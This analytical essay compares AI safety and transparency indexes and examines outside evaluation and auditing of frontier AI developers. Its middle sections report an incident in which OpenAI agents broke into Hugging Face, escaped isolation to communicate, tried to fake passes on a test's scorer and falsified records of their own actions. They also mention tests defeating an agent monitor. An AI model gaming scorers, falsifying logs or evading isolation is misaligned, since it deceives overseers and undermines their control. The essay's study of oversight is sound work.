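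The letter grades also make small differences look larger. The scorecard rounds down and a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C, although the accompanying text lists it as a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its apparent drop may be very small.

A more serious weakness is that the institute can't check what companies tell it. It says it has to assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation. Ratings of American nursing homes show the risk of relying on such reports.

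In July 2026 the institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The same month, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face. The index used evidence only up to 3 June, and one incident doesn't prove a grade wrong, but the reviewers' comments were a better warning than the grade. They had complained that companies barely examined the risks of models used internally, and the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate those risks before broad internal use.

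### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only what companies disclose. The index, which began at Stanford University in 2023, scores each developer's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and 36 how people use it. A company gets a point for publishing how much energy it used in training, whatever the amount. It can also get the point by saying that it doesn't know and naming the supplier that does.

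Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. If they had assigned the same proportions of scores at random, they would have agreed about half the time, so the scores depend far less on personal judgement than a reviewer's letter grade does. The tradeoff for this reliability is that a high score doesn't show that a model is safe.

Other ratings are narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. An index can easily lapse if it depends on one person. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that evaluated how leading developers were trying to prevent catastrophes, and its last update was in September 2025.

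These projects also share material. The Future of Life Institute built on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. It also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, though its own reviewers did the grading. If several indexes give a company similar ratings, that may be partly because they rely on the same evidence.

### How the same companies compare

| Company | Safety grade, December 2025 | Safety grade and score, July 2026 | Answered 2026 safety survey | Transparency score, 2025 |
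|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | Yes | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes | 31 |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | Yes | Not in the index |
| Alibaba | D− | D− (0.87) | No | 26 |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | No | 14 |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | No | 32 |
| Mistral | Not in the index | F (0.33) | No | 18 |
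| IBM | Not in the index | Not in the index | – | 95 |

For the eight companies in both indexes, the correlation between the July 2026 safety scores and the transparency scores is about 0.84. That is much higher than the average of 0.54 between ESG raters, though eight companies are too few for a reliable estimate. Some agreement is expected because a developer that publishes little will score badly in both.

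DeepSeek's rank differs most between the two indexes, at fourth of the eight companies for transparency and seventh for safety. It discloses technical facts that its American rivals do not, such as the hardware it trained on, but it has not published a safety framework. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes a framework and extensive risk tests, but earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model.

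IBM has the highest score in the transparency index's history, but the safety index doesn't include IBM because it covers companies at or near the frontier. IBM published the cost of its model, about $10 million. It probably has fewer secrets worth protecting than a company spending far more to stay ahead of its rivals.

Most of these differences therefore seem to come from scope and, unlike many disagreements between ESG raters, they are fairly easy to trace.

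### What companies disclosed for the transparency index

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. There is considerably better evidence that companies responded at first than that they later lost interest.

In 2023 the research team scored ten companies using public information. For the next edition, in May 2024, it kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Each report contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that had been in the first edition disclosed something new. Some revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. Others explained how they enforced their rules for users, or clarified that they hadn't used human workers to create training data. For three companies, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new disclosures accounted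 for roughly half their points.

This is good evidence that the index caused the disclosures, because companies made them in reports written for it, only seven months after the first edition. The value of the disclosures is less clear. Wan and colleagues later admitted that companies had earned points on some of the old indicators for useless answers, such as saying that a language model was capable of "text generation".

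They therefore rewrote most of the indicators for 2025. Of the 100, only nine stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were altered. Many were stricter. For example, to get a point for describing its model's capabilities, a company now had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model to improve. A company that published the same information as in 2024 could therefore score lower.

The mix of companies also changed. The team added several secretive developers, including xAI. Only seven of the 23 companies it contacted submitted reports, so it compiled reports for six others, which scored about half as high as the seven. For the eight companies whose scores Wan and colleagues give for both years, the average fell from about 53 to 47. That is only a third of the fall in the headline figure, and the stricter questions probably explain some of it.

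Some companies disclosed less than before, though. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. These cases are better evidence than the average score because they compare the same company's disclosure of the same fact over time.

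During the 2025 scoring, companies also responded to the draft scores the team sent them. They clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by nearly ten points. Some of these responses disputed facts that were already public, but others disclosed new information. Earlier research found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models from theft had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index.

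Companies were much less willing to disclose facts that might help a competitor. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 indicators, saying the information was proprietary. Google acknowledged keeping its answers to 30 indicators private, and in some cases said disclosure could reveal trade secrets or help attackers.

The five large companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished near the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from being at the top. If so, the index may lead the companies that disclose least to disclose more, but have little effect on the rest.

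### Promises that companies dropped while being graded

The safety index has had less visible success. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta's grade rose slightly, four companies' grades fell and three stayed the same. No company got above a C+ in either edition, or above a D+ for existential safety in July. The institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one reviewer between editions, so changes to the index could have caused small changes in grades.

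By July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic got a B− for its safety framework, higher than any other company, and kept its overall C+. It may have lost marks for the pledge and gained them elsewhere, but the published grades don't show this, so a company could reasonably conclude that dropping the pledge hadn't hurt Anthropic's grades.

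One argument for conditional pledges is that a careful developer that stops alone may just give the lead to a careless one. But if every developer waits for the others, none will stop. The reviewers thought such conditions encouraged a race to the bottom.

A grade might lead an AI developer to disclose something new but not to keep a pledge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has pledged to pause in some circumstances, sees a 10% chance of having to do so, and would lose $2 billion in sales if it did. Keeping the pledge has an expected cost of $200 million, while publishing a whistleblowing policy might cost $1 million. If the developer thinks a lower grade would lose it $20 million in business, it will publish the policy and drop the pledge. KLD's poor grades also had more effect where improvement was cheap.

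The survey has also had mixed success, with five of the nine companies answering it in 2026. xAI didn't answer, for the first time since the first edition. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, so not answering directly lowers a company's grade. xAI's F was partly due to this, but reviewers also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

Candid answers can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use of its models, and it said that the outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers criticised the delay, which they couldn't have done if OpenAI had left the question blank.

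Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, thinks the survey influences companies. He told Axios that it was "already having an impact in internal discussions" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). He also pointed out that more than half the companies had taken part, after showing little interest at first, which he said "shows that they care". Filling in a questionnaire is weak evidence of that, and Tegmark has an interest in the index seeming influential. His claim is still plausible, because Wisconsin's hospitals worked on their scores even though they expected to lose no patients.

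Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalised open models. Mistral lets customers download its models and add the safety controls they need, and it argued that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a developer stops customers from training away a model's safeguards, which is much harder once they have a copy. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Mistral also scored only 18 in the 2025 transparency index, which assessed a model that customers couldn't download.

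Axios raised a different concern, that several reviewers are known for their worries about advanced AI. One reviewer founded Encode, the group whose general counsel criticised OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Reviewers with other views might have been more lenient about existential safety, where the grades were lowest. But they would probably still have given a company a bad mark for having no safety framework.

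### Changes that would have happened anyway

A company may improve after a bad grade for reasons unrelated to the grade. The institute counts Google DeepMind's addition of manipulation to its safety framework as progress. But Wan and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that Google's framework covered manipulation, and linked this to the EU's code of practice, which lists manipulation among the risks developers must consider. The code is the more likely cause because Google has signed it.

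The same doubt applies to Meta, whose grade rose after it published a fuller framework. SB 53 had already made such frameworks compulsory, and the institute notes that five companies produced fuller ones as legal deadlines approached. The problem will be worse for the transparency index, because the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues wrote their questions to match the official template. If scores for training data rise in the next edition, it will be hard to give the index much credit for the increase.

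The weakened pledges don't prove that grades are useless, because companies might have dropped more of their promises, or dropped them sooner, without the index. We can't check this against a good comparison group because nearly every leading developer gets a grade.

The most convincing evidence therefore comes from facts that companies disclosed directly to an index team. Researchers could get more evidence by adapting the experiment that tested China's transparency index, which kept half the cities' scores secret. There are too few AI developers to divide into two groups, but the AI transparency index team scores 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. It could send companies detailed feedback on a random half of the indicators, leave the questions unchanged for a year and see whether disclosure improved more on that half.

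### Who could make a bad grade expensive?

A low grade gets plenty of publicity. The Future of Life Institute lists the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that covered the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. This publicity matters to the company only if some of the people it reaches can deprive it of money, staff or political freedom.

Business customers may push AI developers to disclose more. In the 2025 transparency index, the four companies that sell models mainly to other businesses averaged 68. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged about 30, and the two that mainly serve consumers averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know where the training data came from and how the model was tested. IBM advertises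 its models partly by warning that some others were trained on pirated data.

All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores. That can't explain the whole gap, because the other three companies that did so, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged only 36. But the result depends heavily on IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which is in the safety index. Amazon, the fourth, scored 39, less than Anthropic or Google. So it is far from certain that business customers could get the same openness from a frontier developer whose model they badly want.

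Customers may also want less of what safety raters reward. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when the two companies introduced new models, Anthropic said its safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, while OpenAI warned that its own might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work. Fewer interruptions can mean that a safeguard has become more accurate, so Anthropic's change isn't necessarily a loss of safety, but the announcement shows which improvement the company expected customers to notice.

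A large buyer could refuse to buy from any developer below a certain grade. Developers would then have a commercial reason to improve their grades, but the rater might have less reason to be accurate, as Partnoy argued about credit ratings.

Insurers could charge developers with bad grades more for coverage against lawsuits and cyberattacks, but they would first need evidence that a D predicts larger claims than a C. With nine companies and few large claims, gathering that evidence could take many years. An insurer might learn more from its own inspection of a developer's security than from an index based on public documents.

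Staff may already care about their employer's grade. Many researchers have strong views on AI safety and could find work at a competitor, so a developer has some reason to worry about what they think of it. This would fit Tegmark's claim about internal discussions. But staff see a great deal that reviewers don't, and those who resign over safety are more likely to be reacting to that than to the grade.

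The evidence of influence is strongest for legislators, though it comes from the index's own makers. Wan and colleagues say that the 2023 transparency index influenced a bill in the US Congress and the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the EU's code of practice. If an index helps shape a law, it can affect even developers that ignore their scores.

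### A statement on the eve of a share sale

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement it had organised against the company. The timing gave investors an unusually clear chance to react. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

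The signatories included the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI development. About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. The organisers' main charges, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, were that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, had in February dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The Center for AI Safety said in its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it was challenging the gap between the company's branding and its conduct.

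Anthropic had defended itself against similar criticism before the sale, when a departing researcher accused it of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports the company's response that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Anthropic cited its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. The safety index supports part of this defence, since Anthropic ranked first overall and in five of the six domains. But the reviewers thought it had backed away from its promises in the scaling policy.

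Tegmark signed the statement four months after his institute had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a grade of only C+. The two positions are compatible, because the highest-ranked company can still be unsafe. But a developer that hoped a top ranking would win over its critics may doubt that the effort was worthwhile.

Some of the critics also had ties to a competitor. Wan and colleagues' acknowledgements list Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, among their xAI contacts for the 2025 index. The charges can be checked without trusting him, and the safety index's reviewers had made one of them independently. But investors should still know about the connection, just as they should know who pays a credit rating agency.

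The sale went ahead, and trading began on 19 November, according to McQue's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* (2026) had earlier described the company pressing on despite mounting concern about AI going rogue. Some investors may still have heeded the critics by staying away or offering less. An event study like Hamilton's can't test this, because Anthropic's shares had no price history when the statement appeared.

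Future grades will be easier to study in this way. But if a bad grade barely moves the share price, investors may have expected it, or they may think it won't affect profits.

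## Can outside evaluators check what AI developers disclose?

Safety indexes depend heavily on documents that developers write about themselves. Outside evaluators, which are independent bodies that test a developer's models or examine its practices, can sometimes check whether those documents are accurate. How much they can check depends mainly on what the developer lets them see.

### From the system card to the office

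Suppose a system card reports that a model tried to sabotage its work in 2 of 1,000 tests. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that readers of public information like this can rarely determine the exact test conditions, whether the result holds outside the test, or whether the company softened or withheld worse findings. A reader of the card also has no way to find out whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests.

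Readers learn even less about the models that a developer's own staff use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require developers to report on internal use but don't specify what to disclose. They want developers to report, for example, how long these models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They accept that some answers would help competitors or attackers, so they suggest giving the public a summary and sharing the sensitive details with regulators and trusted outsiders.

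An outsider can have roughly four levels of access:

| What the outsider sees | What they can check | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Whether the company's documents contradict each other | Whether the documents are true |
| The public model | How the product behaves | Anything about unreleased models |
| The model before release | Dangerous abilities, sometimes with safeguards removed | How the company monitors and contains the model |
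| Internal records and staff | Whether safeguards work in practice, and what happened in an incident | Whether the company has handed over everything relevant |

The Midas Project works from published text. Most evaluations that outsiders have done for developers tested models through a remote connection before release. Outside evaluators have only very recently gained access to internal systems. In March 2026, one staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses.

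Internal material can also show that a published argument is weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

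### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest example so far is the investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

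OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR concluded that the attackers were mainly trying to learn how a cybersecurity test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fake a pass. Their goal had earlier appeared to be getting the test's answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended.

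Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR examined transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning and found small falsifications in about 7% of them. The public couldn't have discovered any of this by reading system cards or testing released models. The finding also shows that evaluators can receive false records from a company that shares them in good faith.

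METR's access improved over time. The original plan was for two days on site, and OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR reported that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI used a simple search for agents that had used the main message board and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one to estimate how much was missing. It concluded that it had the vast majority of the relevant activity, but a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If five messages had been untraceable, for example, the true missing share would probably have been between 2% and 11%.

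METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't search the company's systems or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access either. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident METR was investigating.

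### What OpenAI could withhold

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the later stages of a separate break-in to OpenAI's systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

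Shortly before, METR had described a much broader investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the investigation would examine whether particular training had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months. The agreement METR and OpenAI reached on 29 July left out both questions, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which are central to California's lawsuit.

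OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report had more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased the rest. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. That statement is useful, but only people who have seen the removed material can confirm it.

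Some readers thought these terms too restrictive. One comment on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation under them. It called for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get, required by law if companies wouldn't grant it. The criticism is fair about what the investigation left out. But on the questions it did cover, METR established a good deal that was embarrassing to OpenAI, and OpenAI widened METR's access when METR asked.

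### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want regular audits to replace one-off arrangements like this. A frontier AI auditor would see non-public information, verify the company's claims and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can cause harm even if it is never sold.

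They propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. They recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. They recommend it soon for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

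The scale is a good idea because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week of remote tests to a year of inspections. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse when its assumptions stop being true, since a company might change its monitoring system the week after an evaluator approves it.

Their independence rules address several of the problems that credit raters had. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

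Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they stand to gain from demand for them. The Enron case also weakens their comparison with financial auditing, because Arthur Andersen had access to the company's books and still approved its accounts. Deep access makes an honest audit possible, but the auditor must also be willing to report what it finds.

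### Who decides what the public reads?

An embedded assessment gives evaluators much the same access to systems, documents and colleagues as an employee, usually in the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes options for publication that range from saying nothing, to stating only that an assessment took place, to publishing a summary or a detailed report. It recommends a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the evidence, the limitations and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet acted on.

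The developer would see each report before publication and could remove sensitive information, but not findings it merely disliked. The evaluator would keep control of the text and say whether any removal affected the conclusions. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the developer's board and, if other safeguards failed, to a government body. The developer would then have to publish a plan for dealing with the recommendations.

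Charnock and colleagues also discuss whether evaluators should come when the developer chooses to invite them, at fixed intervals, after serious incidents or unannounced. They prefer continuous assessment, which lets an evaluator test whether a fix has worked. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already use on-site inspection, and their inspectors don't usually need an invitation.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or undermine their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour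 in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

The terms are better than those of the Hugging Face investigation in one respect. Apollo says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the removals limit what they can judge.

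The rules on conversations with staff are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rules protect OpenAI from careless remarks by employees who have misunderstood something. They also give OpenAI considerable control over evidence from employees who know about a problem that doesn't appear in any file. Those employees may already be nervous after the reported dismissals of three colleagues accused of sharing information with evaluators.

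*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the pilot and the choice of partners but argued that it didn't provide the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agreed. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, since OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the results. Such work may well make models safer, but it gives the public less evidence about whether OpenAI's disclosures are true.

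### Audits that are already law

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Its SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's main duties, which include publishing a safety framework. The auditor can see internal evidence that a watchdog can't, but the developer hires the auditor, as in issuer-pays credit ratings.

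The EU's voluntary code of practice tells the developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

California has begun by regulating the evaluators. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a register of evaluators. The state had not yet decided whether the most powerful developers must admit evaluators. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise in November on whether to require embedded evaluators and what should count as an adequate audit.

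### Wanting to be invited back

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the new laws, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". METR said in a footnote to the Hugging Face report that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

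This pressure can affect even evaluators who don't care about money. Suppose an evaluator believes that a blunt report would reduce its chance of investigating the next serious incident from 80% to 40%. It might soften a few sentences in the belief that this serves the public, because it can't find anything if it is shut out. But if every evaluator reasons this way, reports will be consistently gentle and readers won't know how much to correct for it.

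METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 over the six days. METR also says on its website that several developers have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of a model, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. An evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill may therefore lose support for its other work as well as the chance to do the next assessment.

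The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published the letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* in 2026. It says that developers shouldn't own or govern embedded evaluators, have other significant business with them or make any reward depend on what they find. Evaluators should keep editorial control, have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and know that their funding will continue after an unflattering report. The letter also asks each developer to admit several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. Stock analysts' forecasts became less biased when more analysts covered a company, so having several evaluators might help, unless they all compete for the same developer's approval.

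### Shares, donors and job offers

The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the checklist has many loopholes. One question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left last month or has a job offer can truthfully answer no. In an invented example, none of the checklist's specific questions would catch an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, assesses the company and then accepts a job there.

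METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. Another METR report, which evaluated OpenAI, credited someone who had recently left the company, and its checklist omitted this. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment.

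Bak-Coleman finds stricter rules elsewhere. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, for instance.

Donors may also have conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), describes many of the forum's members as part of a network that grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Some wealthy donors have stakes in AI companies, and the standard doesn't require them to disclose those stakes. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money can therefore still depend on a donor who profits when the developer does.

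Bak-Coleman calls the resulting evaluations "clearly captured", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The cases show that conflicts of interest exist and that the checklist misses some of them, but not that anyone changed a finding. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report is evidence against capture. Still, readers can't judge an evaluator's independence from its harsh reports alone, because they don't know what a more independent evaluator would have written.

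### Four remedies and what they cost

There are four main ways to make evaluators less dependent on the developers they examine:

| Remedy | What it would change | Problem it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from a pooled fund | No single developer could cut off an evaluator's income | Developers still decide whom to admit | A levy on developers |
| Assignment by a regulator | Developers couldn't choose a lenient evaluator | An assigned evaluator may do careless work | Officials with the skill to judge evaluators |
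| A right of access for unhired evaluators | Developers couldn't shut out a critic | Nobody pays for the work | More people handling secrets |
| Public funding | Evaluators wouldn't need the industry's money | They may still need its permission | Taxes, and exposure to political pressure |

METR's investigation used $400,000 of computing in six days, or about $67,000 a day. At that rate, 250 working days would cost nearly $17 million. Assuming, for illustration, that three evaluators each cost $500,000 a year, their pay would add only $1.5 million. One such team at each of five developers would cost about $91 million a year. Most assessments would need less computing than an emergency investigation, but a fund could easily spend more on models than on people, and much of its money would go back to the developers. It would be cheaper to make each developer supply the computing free, but the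 requirement would have to prevent developers from reducing the allowance after a bad report.

Having a regulator assign evaluators most directly addresses their wish to be invited back, because their next job no longer depends on the company they have just criticised. The US Senate voted for a similar scheme for credit ratings in 2010, but it never took effect, so there is little evidence of how well it would work. The regulator would have to notice poor work and stop giving jobs to the evaluators responsible, which is difficult when developers and evaluators are hiring the same scarce experts it needs. Developers would also have to trust an evaluator they hadn't chosen with their most valuable secrets.

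A right of access would help evaluators whom developers avoid. But under the SEC's rule 17g-5, credit rating agencies could see the data behind their rivals' deals and still rarely produced unpaid ratings. AI evaluators would need funding as well as access. Each additional team with access also increases the risk of leaks, so a law would probably have to limit access to vetted organisations, and whoever did the vetting could exclude troublesome ones.

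Governments already fund some of this work. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found several ways to get around the safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. This is good evidence that publicly funded evaluators can do useful technical work, but the companies gave access voluntarily. Public funding would do the most to make evaluators independent if it came with a legal right to inspect, as it does for bank examiners.

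None of these remedies stops an evaluator from wanting a job at the company under review. A long ban on moving to a developer would reduce that temptation, but it would also deter some of the few people who can do the work, unless they were paid more. American heart associations have a cheaper rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Someone with a relevant tie to a company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. Similarly, an AI evaluator discussing a job with the developer could help colleagues understand its systems but leave the conclusions to them.
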